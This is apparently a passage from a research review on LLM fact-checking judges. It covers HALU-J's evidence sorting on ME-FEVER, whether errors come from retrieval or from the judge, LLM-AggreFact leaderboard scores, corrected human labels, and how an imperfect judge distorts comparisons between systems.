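To measure sorting, Wang and colleagues had a language model read each critique and list the evidence pieces assigned to each relevance level in it. The evidence-matching rate is the share of pieces whose levels match those in the dataset. Pieces missing from the critique go into a separate group, so leaving one out lowers the rate. The untuned models received examples of the sorted format in their prompts.

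GPT-4-Turbo also scored the critiques from 1 to 100, with instructions to favor those that assess the relevance of each piece of evidence, compare the evidence closely with the claim and invent nothing.

| Model | Verdict accuracy | Critique score | Evidence-matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALU-J | 0.91 | 83.90 | 68.11% |
| HALU-J before DPO | 0.90 | 82.60 | 66.89% |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 85.85 | 61.43% |
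| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.81 | 72.35 | 59.29% |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 0.49 | 66.40 | 52.32% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.78 | 61.30 | 51.22% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.63 | 76.15 | 47.57% |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | 0.13 | 45.20 | 40.86% |

HALU-J had the highest matching rate, but the rates are less impressive when compared with a trivial rule. Four of the seven to nine pieces of evidence in each set are partially irrelevant, so labelling every piece partially irrelevant would score 57% on sets of seven, 50% on sets of eight and 44% on sets of nine. Mistral, Qwen1.5 and Llama-3-8B fall within this range, and Llama-2 falls below it.

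A slightly better rule would be to label a passage completely irrelevant if it does not name the claim's subject, and partially irrelevant otherwise. In the Aegean Sea example, this rule would classify six of the eight passages correctly. If it worked as well on every set, it would score between 67% and 86%, depending on the size of the sets. HALU-J's 68.11% is near the bottom of that range, even though the rule never identifies a highly related passage.

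The difficult part of sorting is separating decisive and misleading passages from background on the same subject. If HALU-J always recognized the two unrelated passages, its overall rate would mean that it classified only about 55% to 59% of the other passages correctly. Labeling all of those other passages partially irrelevant would get between 57% and 80% of them right.

The judge may not be the only source of this problem. The relevance levels record which prompt produced each passage, and Wang and colleagues do not report asking people to sort the evidence independently. GPT-4-Turbo may also have inferred some of the levels in the target critiques wrongly.

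GPT-4o's critiques scored slightly higher than HALU-J's, although the scoring instructions suited HALU-J's format and HALU-J had trained on critiques written by GPT-4-Turbo. The scores agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own. But the scoring prompt did not include the correct label, so a persuasive critique could score well despite reaching the wrong verdict.

These averages probably come from a small number of critiques. Every average is a multiple of 0.05, as would happen if GPT-4-Turbo scored 100 critiques in steps of five. Wang and colleagues conclude from the higher critique score and matching rate that DPO improved the critiques as a whole. The gains were only 1.3 and 1.2 points, and the paper gives no margin of error for either.

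### Whether better sorting leads to better verdicts

Mistral provides the clearest evidence that a model can judge well without sorting well. Its verdicts were nearly as accurate as GPT-3.5-Turbo's, but its matching rate was 8 points lower and no better than the trivial rule could achieve. Qwen1.5 sorted about as well as Mistral, but its verdicts were 29 points less accurate. Wang and colleagues infer that accurate verdicts don't necessarily require accurate matching.

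However, the two measurements used different prompts. Mistral's accuracy of 0.78 comes from replies in its own style, while its matching rate comes from replies in the sorted format. The results show that a model can judge well without writing out a correct sorting, but they leave open whether Mistral distinguished the useful passages in a way its text didn't reveal.

Nayakanti and colleagues found a similar mismatch between verdict accuracy and evidence quality in newer models. They used ContractNLI, a test that asks whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it, and in which people have marked the relevant passages. GPT-5.2 was more accurate than Gemma-4-31B (0.808 versus 0.786), but its quotations matched the human-marked passages less closely (an F1 score of 0.493 versus 0.625).

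They also fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3.5-9B, one only on correct verdicts and the other on explanations with quotations that had led to the correct verdict.

| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | Verdict accuracy | F1 for quoted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.747 | 0.493 |
| Trained on explanations and quotations | 0.797 | 0.556 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 0.896 | 0.564 |

The copy trained only on verdicts became better at both giving verdicts and quoting evidence, although its training contained no examples of selecting evidence. One reason is that a model quotes nothing when it wrongly decides the contract does not mention the statement, so correcting the verdict can also improve the evidence.

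This comparison favors the verdict-only copy in some respects. That copy could use all 7,191 examples, including 253 especially hard ones for which the other method had found no explanation with the right verdict. It also produced no unreadable replies, while the other copy produced 39. Leaving out those 39 items narrows the accuracy gap only from 9.9 points to 8.5. Each method had one training run on one dataset. The same 17 statements recur for every contract in that dataset, so the result may not hold for claims a judge has never seen.

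#### Imposing the sorted format

Wang and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of sorting alone when they told the untuned models to use HALU-J's format. Accuracy on ME-FEVER improved for some models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3-8B, but fell significantly in most cases. If sorting the evidence in writing helped on its own, more models should have improved.

They argue that the models needed training to use the format well, and that HALU-J's lead over Mistral under the same format shows that their framework is effective and necessary. But HALU-J and Mistral differ in both framework and training. HALU-J's verdicts could be better because it learned to sort evidence, or because it learned to judge this kind of evidence, which would help it in any format. A complicated format may also produce more unreadable replies, which could be another explanation for the drop in accuracy.

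Some evidence suggests that a format can hurt an untrained model and help a trained one. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) measured the balanced accuracy of Gemma3-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on LLM-AggreFact. The untuned model scored 55.7% when it answered directly and 51.4% when the prompt asked it to reason first. After fine-tuning on four-fifths of a set of 24,100 examples with written reasoning, with the rest held back for development, it scored 78.1%. A copy trained on the same examples without the reasoning scored 57.5%.

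This is the strongest result in favor of training a judge to write an analysis before its verdict, though the contract experiment pointed the other way. But the copy without reasoning scored 21.7% on a set of scientific claims, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so something other than the missing reasoning may have caused its failure. MiniCheck-7B, which writes no explanation, scored 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact, so a small judge can learn the task from verdicts alone. The reasoning in *ThinknCheck* also concerned one document at a time and did not sort passages into levels of relevance.

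Rao and colleagues found that accuracy was highest with medium-length reasoning. Very long reasoning often went with excessive caution, although difficult claims may simply require more text. HALU-J has to discuss seven to nine pieces of evidence every time, most of them useless for the verdict, so sorting lengthens its reasoning even in simple cases.

Requiring a verdict to follow from the grades can also make it less accurate. In the fact-checking system that Pavlíček and colleagues studied, rules that made the verdict agree with the judge's own assessment of the evidence lowered accuracy on AVeriTeC by six points.

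#### The order of the evidence

Sorting could help simply because HALU-J discusses the most relevant pieces last, just before the verdict.

The position of evidence in a prompt affects how accurately some models check claims. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) placed the evidence for a claim at 11 points in a long prompt and filled the rest with text about llamas. Accuracy was generally highest with the evidence near the beginning or end. Depending on prompt length, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.67 to 0.76 on one dataset with the evidence at either end, but 0.52 to 0.63 with it in the middle. Larger models were often less sensitive to position.

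An ME-FEVER set is much shorter than most of those prompts, and its added passages are more distracting than text about llamas. Reordering is a less reliable remedy when the evidence conflicts. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared prompts that put the correct evidence before the conflicting evidence with prompts that put it after. Putting the correct evidence first helped some vulnerable models considerably, but neither order consistently helped all models.

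These experiments changed the order of the input, whereas HALU-J's input stays shuffled and only its critique discusses the evidence in order of relevance. Training a second judge to discuss the evidence in its original order would show whether the order of the critique matters.

### The missing comparison

Testing whether relevance levels help requires judges that differ only in how they use them. The judges would start from the same model and train on the same claims, passages and verdicts for the same number of steps. One version would write critiques with all three levels. A second would merge partially irrelevant and highly related evidence into one level, and a third would discuss each piece of evidence without assigning a level. A fourth would give only a verdict, to test whether the critiques help at all.

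Wang and colleagues varied only whether the judge was trained with DPO, so they did not run any of these comparisons. No later study appears to have run them on a judge either, which leaves no direct evidence that sorting by relevance level improves a judge's verdicts.

Such a test is feasible because researchers have run similar ones on retrievers, which only have to rank passages. *Beyond Contrastive Learning* found a gain from using four levels of relevance, and *Listwise Generative Retrieval Models via a Sequential Learning Process* (2024) found that three levels worked better than two or one.

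Work on judges has mostly varied whether the necessary evidence is present. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) trains a judge on each claim with complete evidence and again with the supporting sentences removed, and penalizes it for keeping its original verdict after the removal. This teaches the judge to depend on the evidence without grading that evidence by relevance.

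The closest experiment to the missing one is in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 831 examples and varied only the passages that accompanied claims labeled "not enough information". In one version, these passages were all difficult, meaning that they were closely related to the claim but did not settle it. In another, they also included easy cases, such as unrelated passages and a fixed marker in place of evidence. They made a similar comparison with DeBERTa, a much smaller model that outputs only a label.

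The table shows how well each version recognized insufficient evidence when the passage was closely related to the claim. The last column covers 54 examples that people had checked.

| Model | Training passages | F1 for "not enough information" | Share recognized in the checked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Difficult only | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Difficult and easy | 0.82 | 0.86 |
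| DeBERTa | Difficult only | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| DeBERTa | Difficult and easy | 0.80 | 0.92 |

Adding easy passages helped DeBERTa considerably but did not help Qwen2.5-7B on difficult cases. The mixtures for DeBERTa combined several datasets, so the broader mixture may also have contained more training examples. The comparison for Qwen2.5-7B kept the number of examples fixed, and that model is closer to HALU-J in size and type. If its result also holds for HALU-J, ME-FEVER's completely irrelevant passages may add little to a judge's training. The experiment can't show whether sorting evidence by relevance helps, because the models chose verdicts without assigning relevance levels.

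## When a verdict is wrong, is the evidence or the judgement at fault?

A verdict can be wrong because the search missed the decisive passage, or because the judge had the passage and misread it. Training on graded evidence changes only the judge, so its value depends on how many errors the judge causes. Overall accuracy doesn't separate the two kinds of error, so researchers have to save the passages that reached the judge and compare them with evidence that people marked in advance. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026) attributes a wrong answer to the search if the saved passages lack useful evidence, and to the model if they contain it.

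### Errors with complete evidence

For 293 claims, Pavlíček and colleagues tracked the annotated evidence from the collection to the final verdict. They took 100 claims from FEVER, 100 from AVeriTeC, and 93 from FEVER 2.0, which contains claims written to fool fact-checkers. The judge, the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, read at most eight passages per claim.

They first made the evidence very easy to find. The system searched only 46 passages for the FEVER claims and 52 for the FEVER 2.0 claims, all from the annotated evidence. For each AVeriTeC claim, it searched only the questions and answers that annotators had written about that claim. They then repeated the test with 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for the AVeriTeC claims, 72,768 archived web documents.

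The table sorts the errors by where the annotated evidence went missing. It leaves out Wikipedia claims labeled "not enough information" because they have no annotated evidence to trace.

| What happened | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| The collection lacked some of the evidence | 0 | 37 |
| The search missed evidence in the collection | 0 | 28 |
| The search found the evidence, but some did not reach the judge | 2 | 3 |
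| The system failed to complete the check | 4 | 2 |
| The judge had all the evidence, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

With the small collections, the judge had complete evidence for 56 of its 62 errors, so good evidence is not enough to ensure a correct verdict. This 90% share may not hold in practice, because the researchers designed these collections to remove search problems. Accuracy was 81.0% on FEVER, 74.2% on FEVER 2.0 and 65.0% on AVeriTeC.

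In 33 of the 56 cases, the final verdict was "not enough information" although the correct label was "supported" or "refuted". The judge gave that verdict in only 15 of them. In the other 18, it gave a different verdict, which an automatic rule then changed.

One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The judge received a sentence stating that the holiday honors exactly those contributions. It concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted, but its verdict was "supported". Because this verdict had no supporting passage, a rule then changed it to "not enough information".

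Four other claims failed in the same way. The judge's replies put the verdict before the reasoning, which may have contributed to these contradictions. HALU-J's critiques put the verdict last, but the study didn't test whether that order would help.

Another rule removed seven of the nine correct AVeriTeC verdicts that the system lost to its rules. It was meant to check claims about who said what by looking for reporting verbs, but it also reviewed a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" because it matched "states" as a verb.

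When the judge left a claim undecided, it usually seemed to require more explicit proof than the annotators did. It did not accept a passage calling *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* science fiction as proof that the film is not horror. It also did not refute stories that the evidence traced to satirical websites. Claude, Anthropic's language model, proposed these explanations from the saved replies, and no independent annotators confirmed them. None of its explanations for the 33 cases involves an irrelevant passage misleading the judge, so better sorting would probably not have helped there.

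### Errors with missing evidence

With the full collections, accuracy fell to 62.0% on FEVER, 57.0% on FEVER 2.0 and 36.0% on AVeriTeC.

Most of the AVeriTeC errors occurred when evidence was missing. Annotators had cited web pages for 99 of the claims, and the system got 63 of these wrong. The judge's passages included text from every cited page for only six of these claims, so at least 57 of the 63 errors occurred when at least one cited page was missing.

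Missing pages probably explain many of these errors, but the study doesn't prove this. The judge gave at least 30 correct verdicts without having all the cited pages, perhaps because other pages contained the same facts. The evidence also differed in form. In the small collections it consisted of short answers from annotators who knew the verdict, and in the full collections it consisted of extracts from web pages.

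Diagnostic methods often fail to find the step where an error began. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted faults in multi-step searches. When the fault was in the second or third step, a language model and a method that repaired one step at a time each identified the right step in 25% to 48% of failures.

In the Wikipedia results, by contrast, errors on claims with annotated evidence stayed at 27, and almost all the drop in accuracy came from the 65 claims labeled "not enough information". The system got 49 of these right with the small collections and 14 with all of Wikipedia.

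The small collections contained nothing about the subjects of 39 of these claims, so the lack of evidence was easy to see. The full Wikipedia had pages on those subjects, and the judge too readily treated related passages as decisive. In 48 of the 51 errors, it answered "supported" or "refuted". Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the passages justified any of these verdicts, so a few of the labels could be wrong.

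*CLADE* (2026) found a similar effect in question answering. It tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on pages that lacked the exact answer. Pages with no information about the answer made the models abstain 28.5 percentage points more often than having no page did. Pages that named only the answer's broader category raised abstention by just 14.7 points, and many of the additional answers the models gave were wrong.

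More searching did not improve accuracy. Pavlíček and colleagues also tested an agent that chose its own searches, using 714 new Wikipedia claims. It made nearly nine calls to the language model per claim and reached 54.2% accuracy, compared with 55.7% for a single search, a difference within the margin of error.

### A larger judge that declined more often

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, removed search from the test. They used 300 AVeriTeC claims: 105 supported, 105 refuted, 45 with not enough information and 45 with conflicting evidence. They gave the judge the annotators' questions and answers for each claim, mixed with items written for other claims. Most claims came with eight passages in total.

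The added items were the ones worded most like the claim, so they tended to be about related topics. The sets resemble those in ME-FEVER, except that people wrote all the passages and none were written to mislead. The judge also had instructions to grade each useful passage as supporting, partially supporting, refuting or irrelevant.

| Judge | Correct verdicts (of 300) | Correct on supported claims (of 105) | Answers of "not enough information" | Accuracy of other verdicts |
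|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 72 | 93 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 44 | 151 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 44 | 139 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 19 | 218 | 72% |

The smallest judge did best. The 27B model from the same family was slightly more accurate when it reached a decision, but it declined to decide on about half of the claims. Because seven in ten claims were labelled supported or refuted, declining caused more errors than it prevented.

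According to one claim, two named men received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence describes the incident and the sentences but doesn't name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim and called the missing names a minor gap, while the 27B judge answered "not enough information". The correct label was "supported", but the 27B judge had followed its instructions more literally, since they required evidence for the whole claim. Its error was arguably that it applied a stricter standard of proof than the annotators did.

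The result doesn't show that larger models are generally worse judges. The researchers had developed the instructions with the 9B model, which may have favored it. They also used compressed versions of all four models, with extended reasoning switched off.

The order of the passages mattered too. When the 9B judge was given each set five times in different orders, it returned the same verdict every time for only 200 of the 300 claims. Taking the majority verdict raised the number of correct answers from 186 to 196. A judge that reliably picked out the decisive passages would depend less on their order, but some of the variation may be random, since in the earlier study the same 9B model sometimes changed its verdict on an identical request.

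### Verdicts without the annotated evidence

The researchers then removed the annotated evidence and left only the items written for other claims. They tested two judges and two versions of a procedure they call a Tribunal, in which a language model plays each of three roles. Two of the roles propose quotations that support or refute the claim, and the third, an auditor, decides what each quotation establishes.

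| Procedure | Claims decided (of 300) | Decisions that matched the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 43 (14%) | 27 (63%) |
| 27B judge | 21 (7%) | 17 (81%) |
| Tribunal, 9B in every role | 38 (13%) | 28 (74%) |
| Tribunal, 9B with a 27B auditor | 25 (8%) | 19 (76%) |

The procedures therefore still reached a decision on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of these decisions were clearly wrong. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, one passage mentioned a prank website called React 365 in connection with an unrelated story. The 9B Tribunal wrongly attributed the claim to a prank website and declared it refuted.

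But some of the decisions counted in the 7% to 14% may have been correct. The added items were chosen for their similarity to the claim, so some may have contained real evidence about it. A model may also have known the answer already. Choosing at random between "supported" and "refuted" would match the label for about 35% of the whole sample, well below the 63% to 81% in the table. This comparison is only approximate because the procedures selected which claims to decide, but it suggests that many of the decisions were not random guesses.

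A judge of support makes a mistake when it gives a verdict from memory, even if the verdict matches the label. To measure how often this happens, someone would have to read the remaining passages for each decided claim.

*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* tests models by removing the sentences they cited, asking for a new verdict and repeating the process. Models without special training often kept their original verdict. However, the remaining text may still justify that verdict, because FEVER's annotators recorded enough evidence to settle each claim but not every sentence that could settle it. For its training data, the paper therefore used three language models to look for overlooked evidence and added the sentences that most of them selected.

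### Replacing retrieved evidence

Another way to separate the two kinds of error is to keep the judge the same and improve its evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) does this with Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. It uses AVeriTeC and three other datasets: SciFact, which has expert-written biomedical claims; ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts with scientific abstracts; and ClimateFEVER, which checks climate claims against Wikipedia. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points.

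| Dataset | Annotated instead of retrieved evidence, 8B / 70B | Retrieved evidence instead of none, 8B / 70B |
|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | +16 / +14 | +21.6 / +6.8 |
| SciFact | +19 / +18 | +0.3 / +0.3 |
| ClimateCheck | +14 / +15 | −24.4 / −19.4 |
| ClimateFEVER | +20 / +22 | +3.9 / +20.1 |

Annotated evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. With retrieved evidence, switching from the 8B model to the 70B model usually made a smaller difference. On ClimateCheck, retrieved evidence was worse than none. The 8B model scored 52.6% from the claim alone and 28.2% with retrieved abstracts. The 14 points gained from annotated evidence would raise that to only about 42%, still below its score without evidence.

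Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck and that poor evidence misleads the models. But part of the drop may come from marking answers wrong when they fit the evidence the model was given. One ClimateCheck post says that the ice caps are disappearing fast. The search returned an unrelated document about sea-surface temperature, and the model answered "not enough information". The researchers count this as a genuine model error because the correct label was "supports", although the answer was right for the document the model had read.

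A careful judge can lose accuracy when it receives poor evidence, because the score compares its verdict with a label based on different evidence. With no evidence, a model may answer from memory or from hints in the claim's wording, and it gets full credit when it is right.

The same problem affects the study's most striking result. With the same instructions each time, Claude Opus 4.8 judged 51 of 63 AVeriTeC claims correctly (81.0%) with no evidence, 24 (38.1%) with retrieved evidence and 55 (87.3%) with annotated evidence. Usmanova and colleagues do not report how many of the model's wrong answers were "not enough information". Some of the 49-point gap between retrieved and annotated evidence may therefore come from cases where the retrieved passages were insufficient and the model was right to give that answer.

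Deka and Singh found a large gap between retrieved and annotated evidence in biomedicine too. They used 1,752 health claims to test language models that returned only a label. Macro-F1 was 0.331 with the claim alone, 0.343 with abstracts retrieved from PubMed, a database of medical research, and 0.648 with annotated evidence. Smaller classifiers scored 0.547, 0.386 and 0.692, so they did considerably worse with retrieved abstracts than with the claim alone.

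### The errors that graded training can reach

Graded training can't supply a passage that the search never found. If the decisive evidence is missing, the best a judge can do is answer "not enough information". That answer may prevent a false verdict, but it leaves the claim unsettled, and a benchmark will often count it as an error.

Training can help more when a judge mistakes related evidence for decisive evidence, as the 9B judge probably did on many of the Wikipedia claims. ME-FEVER is only partly suited to this, because its true and false claims always come with the passage that settles them, and few of its examples resemble the results of a search that missed that passage. Training that pairs complete evidence with the same evidence minus a decisive sentence fits this problem better.

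Sorting passages by topic also wouldn't settle disagreements about how much evidence is enough. In the bacon case, both Qwen judges recognized the relevant passage but disagreed about whether it proved the claim. Training could give judges a consistent standard, but only if the examples are labelled consistently. If training makes a judge too cautious, it may reject claims that the evidence supports, as the 27B model often did.

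We can infer little from HALU-J's accuracy of 0.91 on ME-FEVER about how it would perform with a real search system, because that test resembles the small collections, where there was almost no evidence for the search to miss.

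## How do judges compare with human annotation?

The most direct way to test a judge is to compare its verdicts with those of people who read the same evidence. ME-FEVER can't be used for this because FEVER's annotators labeled the claims years before GPT-4-Turbo wrote the extra passages. Other datasets include verdicts from people who read the evidence, but people make mistakes and often disagree about how much support is enough.

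### LLM-AggreFact

*MiniCheck* introduced LLM-AggreFact as a collection of ten existing datasets. Its maintainers later added an eleventh, RAGTruth, and opened a public leaderboard. Every item contains one or more documents, a claim, and a human label for whether the documents support the claim (LLM-AggreFact, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*).

In one example, the document is a broadcast interview about airline delays. One speaker says airlines blame the weather and labor problems, which they describe as out of their control. Another replies that he understands the weather, but that airlines should sort out their labor problems. The claim is that airlines consider both factors beyond their control "but experts disagree". The document does not support the claim, because the second speaker disagrees only about labor.

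Language models wrote most of the claims, and nobody planted errors in them. The table shows the size of the test set, using counts from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026).

| Dataset | Source of the claims | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | Summaries of news articles, several sentences long | 501 | 57 |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 285 | 273 |
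| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 554 | 172 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of meetings | 622 | 150 |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 789 | 299 |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 1,121 | 790 |
| ExpertQA | Answers to questions written by experts | 2,971 | 731 |
| REVEAL | Steps in a model's reasoning | 400 | 1,310 |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from a model's answers | 376 | 1,190 |
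| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences with citations | 111 | 247 |
| RAGTruth | Text written from supplied documents | 15,102 | 1,269 |

The score for each dataset is balanced accuracy:

½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)].

A supported claim is a true positive (TP) if the judge accepts it and a false negative (FN) if the judge rejects it. An unsupported claim is a true negative (TN) if the judge rejects it and a false positive (FP) if the judge accepts it. A judge that accepted every claim in RAGTruth would classify 92% of them correctly, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%. The overall score is the unweighted average of the eleven results, so the 358 claims in WiCE count as much as the 16,371 in RAGTruth.

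The benchmark tests whether a judge recognizes support but hardly tests whether the judge can pick out the useful passages from a mixed set. According to *MiniCheck*, none of the original datasets requires a judge to combine evidence from different documents or from distant parts of the same document. Wang and colleagues did not test HALU-J on this benchmark.

### The leaderboard in November 2026

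On the original ten datasets, the best small judge in *MiniCheck* scored 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for AlignScore, the best earlier specialized model. A larger successor, MiniCheck-7B, led an early version of the leaderboard and averages 77.4% on all eleven datasets.

Progress since then has been slow. In November 2026, decision models held the top five places. These models answer a question with a probability instead of generating text, so they write no critique. Hobbs and Hinson compared them with their own system, GauntletScore, which combines the answers of three models from different companies. The table includes the datasets with the lowest and highest scores.

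| Judge | Average | ExpertQA | REVEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5% | 60.0% | 90.6% |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5% | 60.4% | 89.0% |
| Clef | 79.0% | 59.0% | 89.6% |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7% | 60.6% | 90.3% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7% | 59.9% | 90.9% |
| d1-ultra | 78.5% | 60.2% | 91.6% |

Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they published its verdict on every test claim so that others can check the score. GauntletScore leads nimble-v4-max by 79.51 to 79.45, but the difference is meaningless. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, so changing the verdict on one of them changes the overall average by 0.08 points, which is more than the lead. The 95% interval for GauntletScore runs from 78.47% to 80.53%, which includes the averages of all five other judges in the table.

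Judges with similar averages can make very different mistakes. Hobbs and Hinson compared GauntletScore with each of its three component models on a sample of 2,992 claims:

| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
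| General-purpose model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

Model A has a false alarm rate of 10.5%, about half that of the general-purpose model, but it misses nearly a third of the unsupported claims. It might suit an editor who has to review every flagged sentence, but someone checking medical documents might prefer the stricter general-purpose model.

### Errors in the human labels

GPT-4 scored 59.2% on ExpertQA in 2024, and the leading judges of late 2026 still score about 60%. The claims may be extremely hard to judge, but wrong labels would also keep scores low. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han et al., 2025) searched for wrong labels in samples from 14 benchmarks, including all 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact.

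They first removed claims that nobody could check as written, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", and claims copied almost word for word from the document. This left 1,749 claims after balancing. Checking them all by hand would have been slow, at about four minutes each, so they narrowed the search in three steps:

1. Four language models judged every claim and explained their verdicts. The search continued with the 40% of claims on which at least one model contradicted the human label.
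2. Language models checked whether each dissenting explanation was complete, logical and faithful to the evidence. Only 344 claims had an explanation that passed all three checks.
3. Two of the researchers read each of these claims and decided whether the explanation was right and whether the case was debatable.

Of the 344 cases, the label was wrong in 117 (6.7% of the 1,749 claims), 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous, and the model was clearly at fault in only 68. The researchers themselves found the decisions difficult, and their first answers agreed in just 52.4% of cases.

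Of the ambiguous claims, 37.7% involved incomplete or indirect information in the document, 29.6% had vague wording, 20.1% required outside knowledge and 10.1% depended on how precise a number had to be. One verdict depended on knowing that "Red Devils" and "United" are the same football club.

Correcting the labels and removing ambiguous cases changed some datasets much more than others. The number of unsupported claims fell from 50 to 29 in the ExpertQA sample and from 47 to 21 in the AggreFact-CNN sample. Many of the claims that judges were marked wrong for accepting in these datasets were probably not hallucinations.

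The corrections also changed the ranking of judges. The table shows the top five by macro-F1 on the original labels. The last two are open models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

| Judge | Original labels | Corrected labels, without ambiguous claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
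| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

The method may exaggerate MiniCheck-7B's fall. It could remove or reverse a label only if at least one of four general-purpose models had disagreed with it. Other general-purpose models probably disagree with many of the same labels, so these changes would raise their scores more than a specialized judge's. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking to avoid bias, but models that resemble them would still have an advantage. The method could also miss errors, because nobody inspected a claim if all four models agreed with its label.

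### FaithLens on the corrected labels

Si and colleagues used these corrected labels to test FaithLens, the 8-billion-parameter judge trained on explanations from DeepSeek-V3.2-Think. They combined the 11 LLM-AggreFact samples with HoVer, whose claims require several steps of reasoning, for a total of about 1,200 claims.

| Judge | Average macro-F1 over 12 datasets |
|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 |
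| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 84.4 |
| o3 | 82.1 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 56.3 |

These scores can't be compared with the leaderboard's, which use balanced accuracy and the original labels. Most of the datasets contributed only about 90 claims, so the margin of error for a difference between two judges is roughly 3 points, if macro-F1 varies about as much as accuracy. FaithLens was therefore clearly better than o3, but its leads over GPT-5.2 and its own teacher could be due to chance.

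A small judge could plausibly outperform its teacher here, because FaithLens also learned from the labels in its training data. FaithLens's clearest advantage is its lower cost. Judging the 1,200 claims cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

General-purpose models can also improve with a better prompt. When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, 11 of 12 models became more accurate, and o1 became the best judge in their study.

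### Using an imperfect judge to compare systems

Developers often use judges to compare chatbots or summarizers, and a judge's mistakes can distort these comparisons even if its average accuracy is good. Suppose a system makes unsupported claims at a rate *e*. A judge that accepts a share *a* of supported claims and catches a share *c* of unsupported ones will report a rate of

*ec* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*).

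With *a* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.6, a system with a true rate of 10% appears to have a rate of 15%, while one with a true rate of 20% appears to have 20%, so the judge halves the difference between them. In general, it multiplies the difference by *a* + *c* − 1, which is 0.5 for any judge with a balanced accuracy of 75%.

This calculation assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both systems, which keeps their order the same. But the judge's accuracy depends on how a system writes. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five judges on LLM-AggreFact and found that they often missed errors in claims that copied most of their words from the document, and tended to reject supported claims that used different words. A summarizer that paraphrases well could therefore look less accurate than one that copies carelessly.

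GPT-4-Turbo and MiniCheck-7B had similar average scores in this study, 76.2% and 77.4%, but they often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia measured the overlap by dividing the number of claims both judges flagged by the number at least one flagged. It was below 50% on 5 of 14 datasets, counting the four parts of RAGTruth separately. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-Turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones, while MiniCheck-7B's rates were nearly the reverse.

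Judges' errors are larger for whole answers than for single claims, because one unsupported claim makes the whole answer count as unsupported. On the interview summaries in TofuEval, GPT-4-Turbo underestimated one system's rate of unsupported claims by 12.9 points, and its largest underestimate for whole summaries was 29.8 points. Two of the smaller MiniCheck models overestimated the error rates on the same data.

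Godbole and Jia also examined whether judges could tell which pairs of systems differed significantly. On average, GPT-4-Turbo misjudged 26% of pairs and MiniCheck-7B misjudged 20%. The judges either found a significant difference where the human labels showed none or missed one that the labels showed. Neither judge reversed the direction of a significant difference. A judge can therefore help find large differences between systems, but finding small ones requires human labels.

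### The TREC 2024 support study

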